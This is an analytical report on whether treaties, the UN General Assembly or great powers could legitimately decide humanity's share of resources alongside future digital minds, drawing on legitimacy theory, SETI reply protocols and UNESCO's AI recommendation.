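# Can International Bodies Decide for All of Humanity? Legitimacy and the Division of Resources with Digital Minds

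## The question and the tests of legitimacy

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally. It might be an AI system or a simulation of a human brain. Nobody has yet shown that one exists. If digital minds come to exist in large numbers, they will need energy, materials and space, as humans do. Someone may then have to decide how much of the world's resources stays with humans. In this report, that part is called humanity's share, and a settlement is a standing agreement or rule that fixes it, together with the terms for changing it.

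Humans divide resources among themselves through markets, laws, and sometimes wars, without anyone speaking for the species as a whole. A settlement with digital minds is different because humanity would be one of the parties. Humanity has no government, only nearly two hundred states and many international bodies with narrow powers. It isn't obvious that any of them, or all of them together, could make a promise on everyone's behalf and have the right to make it.

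### The division problem

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) poses the problem in this form. It starts from the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible. The monster gains more from any sacrifice than everyone else loses by it, so utilitarianism seems to require that we all sacrifice ourselves to it. Shulman and Bostrom think that computers could make something like this real. They prefer the more neutral term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

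"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways that digital minds could get more well-being from resources than humans do. Software copies quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could outgrow the human one within a fraction of a human lifetime. Digital minds may also need less energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. On fast hardware, a digital mind might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Other routes depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, engineers could build minds that feel intense and lasting pleasure. If it is getting what one wants, they could build minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy. The number of routes strengthens the argument, since only one has to work.

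The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Suppose governments pay everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans do. If everyone receives an equal payment, a fast-growing digital population will reduce it below what a human needs to survive. If governments instead spend the money wherever it does the most good, they will fund a year of life for a digital mind before they fund a day for a human. Voting raises the same problem, because an enormous digital majority would control taxes and property rules under ordinary democratic principles.

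Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies:

- (A) humans get 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B). For someone who cares about humans in the ordinary way, (C) may be more than 90% as good as (A), because an economy full of digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. So both have reason, beforehand, to give up some chance of their favourite outcome for a better chance of (C). Suppose that (A) and (B) are equally likely and that each side counts the other's favourite as worth nothing. Each side can then expect half the value of its best outcome on average, while (C) would give one side at least 90% and the other nearly all of it. Shulman and Bostrom add that (C) hedges against being wrong about morality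 and makes sense as realpolitik.

The percentages are illustrations, and how well humans do under the bargain depends heavily on growth. One ten-thousandth of all resources equals what humans have now only once the total has grown ten-thousandfold. The same split made today would ruin them. A workable settlement would therefore have to set a date or a minimum as well as a fraction.

Digital minds can't agree to anything before they exist, and that is when (C) looks attractive. The early bargain is therefore between humans who hold different moral views, some of whom care about the minds still to come.

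Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which both populations do well than to find an arrangement that stops one side from trampling the other afterwards. They want institutions, or some other means, that could protect human interests indefinitely, even when digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. One possibility is to create a large majority of digital minds who have good lives, want to keep the arrangement, and would pass that wish on to their successors. Shulman and Bostrom don't fully resolve whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's consent in this way. They also think that limits on copying could be fair if we would accept the same limits for humans who could duplicate themselves. For instance, a person who made voting clones might have to share one vote with them.

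They leave open who would agree to this on behalf of humans, and there may not be much time to work it out. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and argue that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before that happens. They list the rights of digital beings and property claims on resources beyond Earth among the areas where people should start designing institutions early.

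### Hypothetical minds, and no plan for them

People who follow the subject disagree about whether digital minds are close, or even possible. In mid-2026 the Digital Minds Newsletter reported that the philosopher David Chalmers thinks no available test can settle whether an AI system is conscious, and considers the evidence on both sides weak. The same issue covered an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV denied that AI systems have experiences at all. It also covered an assessment in which the AI company Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.8 is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake.

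Others would rather prevent the creation of digital minds that could claim resources. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, insists that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way if humanity is to flourish. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue more cautiously that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They recommend building networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If every state and company took that advice, nobody would need a settlement, but a single one that built digital minds anyway would give rise to the claims. A rule to stop it would also be a decision on behalf of humanity, and would need authority just as a settlement would.

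The most detailed forecasts come from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, who surveyed 67 people in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and neighbouring fields in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind fairly strictly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle, and 20% that they would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The sample probably over-represents people who think the topic important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, so the dates deserve less weight than the finding that only 12% of participants thought a digital mind would probably never be created.

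On super-beneficiaries the same experts were much more doubtful. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for it. The commonest answer was zero and the median 7.5%. Participants doubted that anyone could build such minds so quickly or would have a commercial reason to, and some doubted that the comparison even makes sense. This does less damage to Shulman and Bostrom than it seems to, because their category also covers minds of ordinary capacity that are very cheap to run, and because sheer numbers are enough to create the problem. The median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. (Both forecasts assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives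 by 2040.)

Caviola and Saad also wrote that, to their knowledge, no government or international governmental organisation had devised a plan for the emergence of digital minds. They noted that the subject is absent from the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, the EU's AI Act and the UN advisory body's report on governing AI. That still seems to be true at the end of 2026. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, and placed none above "Partially Prepared". The United Kingdom came first with 49 points out of 100, partly because it has a law on animal sentience with a standing committee to examine government policy. Language models did much of the scoring and experts reviewed it, so small differences between countries mean little. Noise is less likely to explain the general finding, but that finding concerns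 national preparedness and is only indirect evidence about international organisations.

### Three possible mandates

A mandate is authority that others give a body to decide on their behalf. For a settlement there are three obvious candidates.

The first is a universal treaty, which every state is meant to join. Its authority would come from state consent, meaning a government's agreement to accept an obligation, usually by ratifying the treaty. The second is a decision of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, whatever its population. The third is a great-power mandate, in which the few states strong enough to enforce a decision make it for everyone. The word "mandate" may not fit here, since it is doubtful that anyone authorizes these states to decide.

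That alone is not reason enough to dismiss the great powers. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade, mostly in a few powerful countries, above all the United States and China. A settlement that those two governments ignored would have little effect. But their power to enforce a decision does not by itself give them the right to make it.

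### The right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates two senses of legitimacy that are often confused. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and using penalties or rewards to get others to comply. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has that right. People who argue about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually arguing about whether it has the right to rule. A good opinion poll could establish whether people believe it does, but not whether they are correct.

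Buchanan and Keohane split the right to rule into two parts. Those who run the institution must have a moral justification for making rules and seeking compliance, and those who live under the rules must have "content-independent" reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere when others do. A content-independent reason is one that holds whatever you think of the particular rule. If you join a club and agree to its rules, you have a reason to follow even the ones you consider silly. A settlement needs reasons of this kind because some people will think 0.01% far too little and others will think it too much, and the decision can settle the matter only if people who dislike the number also have a reason to follow it.

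Buchanan and Keohane deliberately use a weaker notion of authority than philosophers usually apply to states. It doesn't include a duty to obey every rule, or a right to use force, because most global institutions have no force to use. A settlement might need more authority than this, because someone would have to stop a state or company that quietly took resources the agreement had assigned elsewhere. So their conditions are probably a minimum for a settlement body, whose authority would fall somewhere between that of the WTO and that of a government.

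Belief in an institution's legitimacy also matters in practice, because international institutions depend on support from publics and governments. Buchanan and Keohane expect that support to be steadier when it rests on moral reasons than when it rests on self-interest or fear, because interests shift and threats lose their credibility. They also distinguish legitimacy from justice. People disagree so much about what justice requires that they could not agree on which institution to support if only fully just ones had the right to rule. Any progress towards justice also needs working institutions. On this view, a body could have the right to set humanity's share of resources without finding the ideal share.

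### What might give a body that right

On the simplest account, an institution is legitimate if states consent to create it through the recognised procedures of international law, so legitimacy is more or less the same as legality. A universal treaty fits this account well. The account's weakness is that many consenting governments have no democratic claim to speak for their people.

A second account bases legitimacy on democratic authorisation, which in its full form would give everyone on Earth an equal say. It rests on the attractive idea that those affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions for it don't exist. There is no worldwide political structure through which people could control global institutions, and no worldwide public used to discussing common affairs. A federation of existing states would include the undemocratic ones.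 A democracy worth having also includes a free press, protection for minorities and checks on officials, which a global ballot would not provide.

A body may also have the right to rule because it delivers something valuable that nobody else can. Great powers would rely on this account most, because they have the weakest claim to anyone's consent. Buchanan and Keohane partly agree with it, since they think the case for having global institutions is mainly about benefits, but they deny that serving people's interests is the same as having a right to rule them. Good results also can't authorise a settlement at the start, because they would come in over decades or centuries, quite possibly after anyone could reverse the decision.

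Buchanan and Keohane's own proposal, which they call the Complex Standard, takes something from each of these accounts.

It begins with the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. An old signature isn't enough, and they suggest that states might have to reaffirm the founding treaty from time to time. A single refusal doesn't make an institution illegitimate. For example, a democracy fighting an unjust war can't delegitimise a body that restrains unjust wars just by objecting to it. In their view, a body without democratic consent is illegitimate unless there is some special reason to think otherwise. But they don't think this consent is sufficient, partly because democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect everybody else.

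The next three conditions concern substance. *Minimal moral acceptability* means that the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, which are physical security, liberty and subsistence. A settlement that gave people a fixed percentage would fail this condition if it left them without enough to live on, as the equal basic income would in Shulman and Bostrom's example, no matter who had voted for it.

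*Comparative benefit* means that the institution provides something people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better, respect the same basic rights and not be too hard to switch to. *Institutional integrity* means that the institution's conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals. The example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his circle, and the most serious charge against the UN was that its overseers had not followed its own accountability procedures. A body that looked after humanity's share would handle far more money than the programme did.

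The more of these three conditions an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. In a grim enough situation, an institution that fails a condition might still be legitimate if there is no acceptable alternative and it is able and willing to improve.

The last part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires an institution to produce reliable information and give it, in usable form, to those who hold it to account, because outsiders often can't tell whether the institution meets the other conditions. The institution must also justify its important policies in public and let critics challenge the terms of accountability, including the choice of who holds it to account. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. These requirements work only if independent outside organisations check what the institution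 publishes and combine the information. An institution that keeps refusing to disclose information gives people grounds to presume the worst.

### Sovereignty and permanence

The main objection is that international bodies violate democratic sovereignty when they constrain what a democracy's citizens have decided by a fair process. Buchanan and Keohane reply that these critics either assume what they need to prove, that a people's will should face no limits for the sake of outsiders, or underestimate how much democracies depend on global institutions. In their view, a body that stops a democratic public from ignoring the serious harm it does abroad helps that democracy act justly.

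This argument is persuasive when a country is harming its neighbours. It seems weaker for a settlement, which would limit what the citizens of every democracy could keep for themselves and their descendants, partly for the benefit of minds that don't exist yet. A public's duty not to harm outsiders may be a good reason for it to accept some limit, but it doesn't establish who may set that limit on the public's behalf, or whether anyone may bind its descendants.

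Buchanan and Keohane want institutions whose goals and terms stay open to revision, because nobody yet knows what global justice requires. Shulman and Bostrom want an arrangement that lasts indefinitely, which creates a tension that Buchanan and Keohane had no reason to consider. A settlement that is easy to revise gives humans little protection once digital minds are the majority, but one that nobody can revise would lock in its writers' guesses. One could perhaps entrench a minimum for humans and leave everything above it open to revision, as constitutions do with basic rights, but someone would still need the authority to entrench that minimum.

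### Five tests

The Complex Standard is meant for existing institutions that people can observe at work. A settlement body doesn't exist, so the tests for it have to concern how people would set it up and what powers it would have. Good results are not a separate test, for the timing reason given above, though there would be no point in having the body without the prospect of some benefit. All five tests concern authority among humans, and a body whose mandate passed them all would still represent only the human side of the division.

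- Authorisation: who empowered the body? State consent and democratic authorisation are rival answers to this, and Buchanan and Keohane's presumption in favour of consent from rights-respecting democracies lies between them.
- Representation: whose voices count, and how much? A body can have impeccable legal origins and still give a microstate the same weight as India, or let its largest funders decide.
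- Accountability: who can correct or remove it? Buchanan and Keohane break accountability into standards, information about whether the body meets them, and the power to impose a penalty when it doesn't. The penalty is the difficult part once a body controls resources on this scale.
- Reach: may it bind those who refuse? They may be non-parties, states that never joined the treaty, or dissenting states, which belong to the body but oppose a particular decision. A settlement that binds only the willing leaves the unwilling free to take what they like.
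- Limits: what may it not give away? Subsistence is the clearest case. The power to revise the settlement may be another, because a body that surrendered it would be deciding for every later generation, and none of them will have had a say.

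## Replying to extraterrestrials: rules for speaking for humanity

Scientists in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have already written rules about who could address another kind of mind on humanity's behalf. They mostly point radio telescopes at stars and listen, and they haven't found anyone. Their rules, like a settlement with digital minds, concern a party that may never appear.

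### What the declarations require

The oldest rules are in the *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) of the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organisation of space specialists. Most of the nine principles concern verifying and announcing a signal, but under the eighth nobody should reply "until appropriate international consultations have taken place". The academy left the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement.

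The declaration was a promise among the people and institutions doing the searching. Michaud, a former American diplomat who had helped create it, stressed in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (1998) that it was neither law nor a UN document, and that adherence was voluntary. Five other space and astronomy organisations endorsed it, and by his account every significant American search project but one adhered to it. It covered a small profession well, but no government was a party to it.

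The academy's 2010 revision made the rule on replies stricter. Bilder's *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* quotes the new wording, which required signatories to seek the "guidance and consent" of a broadly representative body such as the United Nations. Consent demands more than consultation, because someone who only has to consult the world can transmit even if most people object.

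The current version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), returns to consultation. Under it, researchers should cooperate with talks held through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, and nobody should reply while the outcome is pending. The text no longer mentions consent and doesn't specify what would count as an outcome. It leaves the procedure to a separate agreement, as the academy first did in 1989.

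When the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced this update, it called replying a decision that belongs to all of humanity and said more than 350 researchers and practitioners had been involved in the revision. But Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), who led the work, report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses. In an earlier round, about 15% of the academy's SETI committee had replied. They also decided that the declaration should have no signatories and that the SETI community should be collectively responsible for it, so no particular observatory has promised to follow it.

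A low response rate isn't a serious defect in a code of professional conduct that only tells the academy's own profession not to decide for humanity. It would be one if the academy were making that decision itself. Asking colleagues to keep quiet takes very little authority, far less than giving someone permission to speak for everyone, which the academy has never claimed it can do.

### The rules for replies, and what the UN did with them

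The International Academy of Astronautics tried to write the separate agreement in its *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), which sets out two stages. First, the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space and other organisations would discuss whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any interested state could take part, and the aim would be consensus recommendations. The General Assembly would then consider making the decision. Any message would go out on behalf of all humankind rather than from individual states, its content would reflect humanity's broad interests, and the public would see it before transmission. No state was to send anything until the consultations had taken place.

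Judged by the five tests, this is a real attempt at a mandate. It names a body that could authorise a message, lets every state join the discussion, and puts some limit on the content. It is weak on reach, since the only sanction is that states shouldn't cooperate with anyone who ignores the rules. Seeking consensus could also let one determined government hold up a recommendation.

*A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*, the International Academy of Astronautics position paper that accompanied the draft, explains why the academy chose the UN. It argues that policy bodies should handle the sending of a message because it is a policy question and not just a research project, and that the UN is the most universal of these bodies. But only a member government could put the subject on the space committee's agenda. In the mid-1990s the academy's president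 wrote to the foreign ministers of the committee's member states, asking them to consider introducing the draft. Some governments were interested, but none agreed. Michaud thought each wanted another to go first.

By 2000 the academy was asking for much less. Ernst Fasan, who chaired its subcommittee on the subject, wrote in a report for the International Academy of Astronautics (2000) that the academy wanted the UN committee to mention its presentation briefly in the annual report and to let the UN's space office have a copy of the paper. The committee agreed. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2000) records that the office would keep the paper on file for review. It also records an unnamed delegation's view that the issue deserved serious consideration but not necessarily immediate action. Fasan was delighted, with good reason, since the academy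 got what it had asked for. But the committee had not taken a position on who may speak for humanity, and the consultation procedure still does not exist.

States had no signal to answer and more urgent things to do, as the academy had predicted, so their failure to act doesn't necessarily mean they rejected the idea. A proposal about digital minds could easily stall for similar reasons as long as most governments regard such minds as hypothetical.

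### Messages without a mandate

While the academy was working on replies, other people were sending messages to extraterrestrials without having received any. On 16 November 1974, a small team led by the astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to beam 1,679 binary digits at a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The message included a crude map of the solar system, a graphic of the composition of DNA and a human stick figure, according to American Scientist's *Who Should Speak for the Earth?* (2021). Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* reports that Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, responded by asking the International Astronomical Union to denounce such messages.

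Hatfield and Trueblood, in *SETI and Democracy*, counted the people behind the early messages. About four people wrote the Arecibo message. Three composed the plaques on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft in three weeks. A committee of six chose the contents of the Voyager records over about a year, and NASA vetoed some of the choices. Later senders tried to involve more people. In 2008, half a million users of the social network Bebo helped choose the content of "A Message From Earth", but they voted on what to send, not on whether to send it, and they did not represent humanity as a whole.

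Supporters call this practice METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or active SETI. Bilder counts at least twelve such transmissions up to 2020. In 2017 the organisation METI International sent one from Norway towards a star 12.4 light years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s, far sooner than any reply to the Arecibo message.

The academy's own committee split over METI. Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017) reports that the committee passed a resolution at a congress in Valencia in October 2006 allowing transmissions without international consultations. Michaud and John Billingham, who had led NASA's search, resigned in protest. (Centauri Dreams' *Remembering John Billingham* (2013) dates the resignations to 2007.) In Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?*, the writer David Brin accuses leading SETI astronomers of removing obstacles for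 people who wanted to transmit. One of them, Seth Shostak, denies it and sees no clear criteria for regulating transmissions.

The declaration of 2026 doesn't settle the dispute, because a footnote excludes METI. Oddly, under its terms a scientist who detects a signal should wait for the world to confer before answering, while someone who has detected nothing is free to transmit. The academy's position paper had treated the two cases as essentially the same question.

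### May a few people take a risk for everyone?

Critics of METI argue that if a message might cause a catastrophe that everyone would suffer, a handful of people with a transmitter have no right to take that chance for the rest. They can argue this without believing that aliens are probably hostile. In 2015, 28 scientists signed a statement that a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion must take place before any message is sent. Even *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), which defends sending messages, accepts that METI is a commons problem in which individuals may decide the course of history for everyone, however slight the risk.

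The most common reply is that it's too late to hide, because radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away a civilisation could detect our transmissions in an hour of observation with the best radio telescope we will have in the near future. Mobile phone networks could be detected from 4 light years away, roughly the distance to the nearest star, and the signals we send to our space probes from 65 light years. Planetary radar, which they group with the Arecibo message, could be detected from 12,000 light years. A deliberate beam can therefore reach about 3,000 times as far as the leakage from phones.

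So leakage hasn't revealed us to anyone whose technology resembles ours. Shostak is concerned with more advanced listeners. He estimates that an antenna the size of Chicago could pick up our broadcasts from a few hundred light years away, and a society able to send ships here would surely have big antennas. The figures from Sheikh and colleagues can't refute that, since they are based on a receiver at our own level of technology. The figures also create a difficulty for METI's critics. Astronomers use planetary radar to study asteroids, and nobody expects them to consult humanity first. A principle that forbids a few people to impose any risk on everyone would rule out this radar too, so the critics need either a threshold of acceptable risk or a reason why intending to be heard makes a difference.

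I think intention does matter, though for a different reason from risk.

Unlike a television broadcast, a message from "Earth" claims to represent humanity, and a distant listener can't tell whether it is private or official. Some opponents of prior consultation appeal to free speech, but Michaud, in *Active SETI Is Not Scientific Research*, objects that few of them address the sender's responsibility to the human species. The right to speak for oneself doesn't obviously extend to speaking for everyone else, especially when humanity can't disown the message in time because a correction sent a year later would arrive a year after the original.

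METI's defenders also argue that no competent authority exists to give permission. No treaty deals specifically with messages to aliens. In 2010 several British newspapers reported that the UN was about to appoint the astrophysicist Mazlan Othman as its ambassador to extraterrestrials, but Othman denied it. States have given at least one international body, the International Seabed Authority, a duty to act for mankind, but only over minerals on the deep ocean floor. Douglas Vakoch, who founded METI International, told Nautilus that consultation is a nice principle but almost impossible to enforce, and that people are unlikely to agree on what to say.

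This argument gives good reason to doubt that a rule would work, but it gives little support for a right to transmit, because people may need permission even if nobody can give it. It does expose a problem with the critics' default. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) calls for a moratorium until there is an international consensus. If consensus never comes, the people who prefer silence win permanently without having persuaded anyone. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) adds that only discovering extraterrestrials could resolve how risky METI is, so a moratorium that waits for the risk to become clear may never end. A moratorium that waits for consent is less vulnerable to this problem, since people can agree to take a risk they can't measure.

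Hatfield and Trueblood commissioned a survey of 2,000 British adults in September 2019, asking how humanity should determine its response to an unambiguous message from extraterrestrials. A team of scientists was the most popular choice, with 39%. Elected representatives got 15%, and a planet-wide referendum and a citizens' assembly got 11% each. The survey covers one country and bears only on legitimacy in the sociological sense. Hatfield and Trueblood think that experts suit questions with clear answers, and that trade-offs call for political judgement. Dividing resources with digital minds is mostly a trade-off. AI researchers might be able to estimate how much energy a digital mind needs, but that would give them no special claim to decide how much humans should give up.

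### How far the comparison goes

In both a reply to aliens and a settlement with digital minds, someone would act on behalf of the whole human species, the act may be irreversible, and no one has been appointed to speak for humanity. Creating digital minds is probably a closer parallel to an unauthorised transmission than reaching a settlement with them. A single company could create them without asking anyone, and undoing this by deleting the minds might be a serious wrong.

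But humans would make these minds, so unlike with aliens, we could decide which kinds to build, how many, and on what terms before there was anyone to negotiate with. They would also live under human law, on hardware in some state's territory. If a company or a government promised them a share of the world's resources without a mandate, other states could refuse to honour the promise, whereas nobody can recall a radio signal. Refusing might still be unfair to digital minds that had relied on the promise, and dangerous if they were powerful by then.

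Competition for resources makes the authority problem harder. For a single reply to represent humanity, everyone else only has to refrain from transmitting. A settlement over resources requires people to give things up for generations, so a duty to consult would not be enough. This competition also weakens the case against a treaty, because dividing resources would concern every country. Bilder sees no immediate need for a treaty on SETI, partly because it mainly concerns a few countries and their scientists, and partly because a treaty with few ratifications might weaken the existing norms.

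Michaud pointed out that interstellar distances leave little need to hurry a reply. Humanity can stay silent this year and still transmit next year, so "no reply until we have consulted" is a cautious default. A division of resources has no such default once digital minds exist. If nobody decides on humanity's share, digital minds and their owners will use whatever markets and property law allow them to acquire, and any later settlement will have to start from what they already hold.

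## The UNESCO recommendation on AI: what state consent shows

States have already taken a common position, on paper, on one question that a settlement would raise, which is whether an AI system can hold rights or property in its own name. That position is in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's General Conference, where each of the 193 member states has a seat, adopted the text by acclamation on 23 November 2021, without a counted vote. States rarely come closer to unanimity, so the recommendation is a good case for asking how much the consent of states reveals about the consent of the people who live in them.

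### The provision on legal personality

Under paragraph 68, member states should make sure, when they write regulations, that final responsibility for what AI systems do always rests with "natural or legal persons". The key clause is that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves." A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is anything else the law allows to hold rights and duties, such as a company, which can own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court.

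An AI system without legal personality can't own anything. If every state followed paragraph 68, no digital mind could own any of the world's resources in its own right, and humans and their organisations would legally keep all of them.

*From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes making something a legal person because it is useful, as with companies, from doing so because the thing matters morally. Paragraph 68 appears among rules on liability and deals with usefulness, so it should not be treated as humanity's considered answer to digital minds. If a self-driving car were a legal person, Chesterman points out, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the harm it causes, although the car owns nothing. That is a good reason to deny legal personality to today's products, but it has little bearing on what we would owe a mind that can suffer.

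The wording might also let an AI system control property through a company that humans supervise only in name, because the final text calls for human oversight but accepts companies as legal persons. *Legal personality & AI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to a similar sentence in the first draft because it seemed to rule out a legal entity run entirely by an autonomous system. The post argued that a company is already a sort of artificial agent.

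### How the negotiators reached agreement

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how the recommendation was written. UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts, with an eye to geographical balance, and they wrote a first version in the spring of 2020. Governments could then send written comments, and 48 member states did. Experts nominated by 102 member states attended the online negotiations in April and June 2021. The April session covered so little of the text that most of the work moved to informal consultations, where 130 experts from 70 countries discussed more than 300 amendments in twelve days.

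Nearly half of UNESCO's members took no part in the meeting that finished the text. They had received the drafts and could have objected, though a small foreign ministry can't send someone to every meeting. Their silence may have meant agreement, indifference or a lack of staff.

UNESCO recorded a strong consensus for keeping the provision on legal personality. It also recorded a comment from Japan that states shouldn't end discussion of the subject, because there was no international consensus on it and it might matter later. Both records can be accurate, since a diplomatic consensus only means that no state objects strongly enough to block the text. Japan let the provision pass despite its doubts, which the adopted text doesn't mention.

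The recommendation isn't binding. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that Russia proposed and that several delegations thought unnecessary in a non-binding document. The lack of legal force also made agreement easier. When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to national legislation, a large majority refused, partly because the text was non-binding. In the last debate, on the role of businesses, delegates resisted softer wording for the same reason. Governments will accept stronger language when they are free to ignore it, so their acceptance of paragraph 68 is weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty that could require them to give something up.

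The text also leaves each government free to decide, under its national law, whether to make an AI system a legal person. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could do this today and that other states would probably recognise the new legal person, but that no legal system has to do it or should.

The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021 and attended the negotiations only as an observer. According to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025), it left in 1984 for two decades, withdrew again in 2017, returned in 2023, and announced a third withdrawal in July 2025. The White House objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes, to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals, and to the admission of Palestine as a member, but did not cite AI. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Brookings' *What the US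 loses by exiting UNESCO*. By then, the recommendation will have been addressed to the country with the leading AI companies for about three and a half years without that country having adopted it.

UNESCO's ambitions here are modest. In September 2026 its head, Khaled el-Enany, proposed that the agency moderate the global debate on AI risks (Arab News, *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate*, 2026). That role requires the trust of the participants but no mandate to decide for them.

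### From a person to a ratified treaty

Suppose states did write a universal treaty to fix humanity's share, and all of them ratified it. In what sense would a nurse in Portugal or a farmer in Laos have agreed? The usual answer is that they agreed through a chain in which people choose a government, the government instructs its negotiators, the negotiators settle on a text, and a parliament or head of state ratifies it.

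The chain of consent breaks at the first step, between people and their government, wherever people can't choose that government. It also breaks there for many people in democracies who can't vote, including children, prisoners in some countries, and foreigners who may have lived there for decades. Stateless people have no government to consent for them. Taiwan's 23 million people elect their government freely, and its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, but Taiwan isn't a UN member and usually can't join UN treaties.

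People who do have a vote cast it mainly on other matters. Presumably no government has won or lost an election over the legal personality of AI. This gives negotiators a lot of freedom, which they use to bargain. In the UNESCO talks, many delegates withdrew amendments that found no support. Negotiations could hardly succeed otherwise, but they may produce a text that no electorate would have chosen.

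Ratification ought to let a country check what its negotiators have done. A recommendation doesn't need ratification, so the UNESCO case lacked this check. For treaties, practice varies. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote. In many other countries, the legislature approves almost anything the executive submits.

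A government can also consent because it can't afford to refuse. Buchanan and Keohane cite the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the World Trade Organization. Poor countries accepted the new rules, but their consent was only nominal because the alternatives were so unattractive. The United States and the European Community were leaving the old trade agreement for the new one, so a country that stayed behind would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Under international law, the threat of force makes a treaty void, but economic pressure generally doesn't. If the countries with the most advanced AI offered a share of the proceeds to every state that ratified a settlement, few poor countries could refuse, whatever they thought of the terms for their descendants.

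Even freely given consent loses force over time, because practically everyone alive at ratification will be dead 120 years later, and the settlement will then govern people who never had a chance to agree to it. Ordinary treaties also last longer than the people who made them, but this causes little trouble because governments can renegotiate or leave. The United States' withdrawal from UNESCO, for example, takes effect only about 17 months after it was announced. A settlement meant to last could not allow such an easy exit. The UNESCO recommendation includes the interests of future generations among its objectives, but protecting people's interests is different from having their agreement.

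### How much of humanity would have consented?

We can roughly measure the break at the start of the chain, between people and their governments. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg classifies governments using the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but only 26% of people live in the democracies. So if every state ratified a settlement, about 26% of humanity would have consented through a freely elected government.

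Buchanan and Keohane's condition is stricter because it also requires respect for citizens' rights. The nearest V-Dem category is liberal democracy, which requires checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law as well as free elections. That category covers 31 countries with 7% of the world's people. The United States lost that classification in 2025 after more than fifty years.

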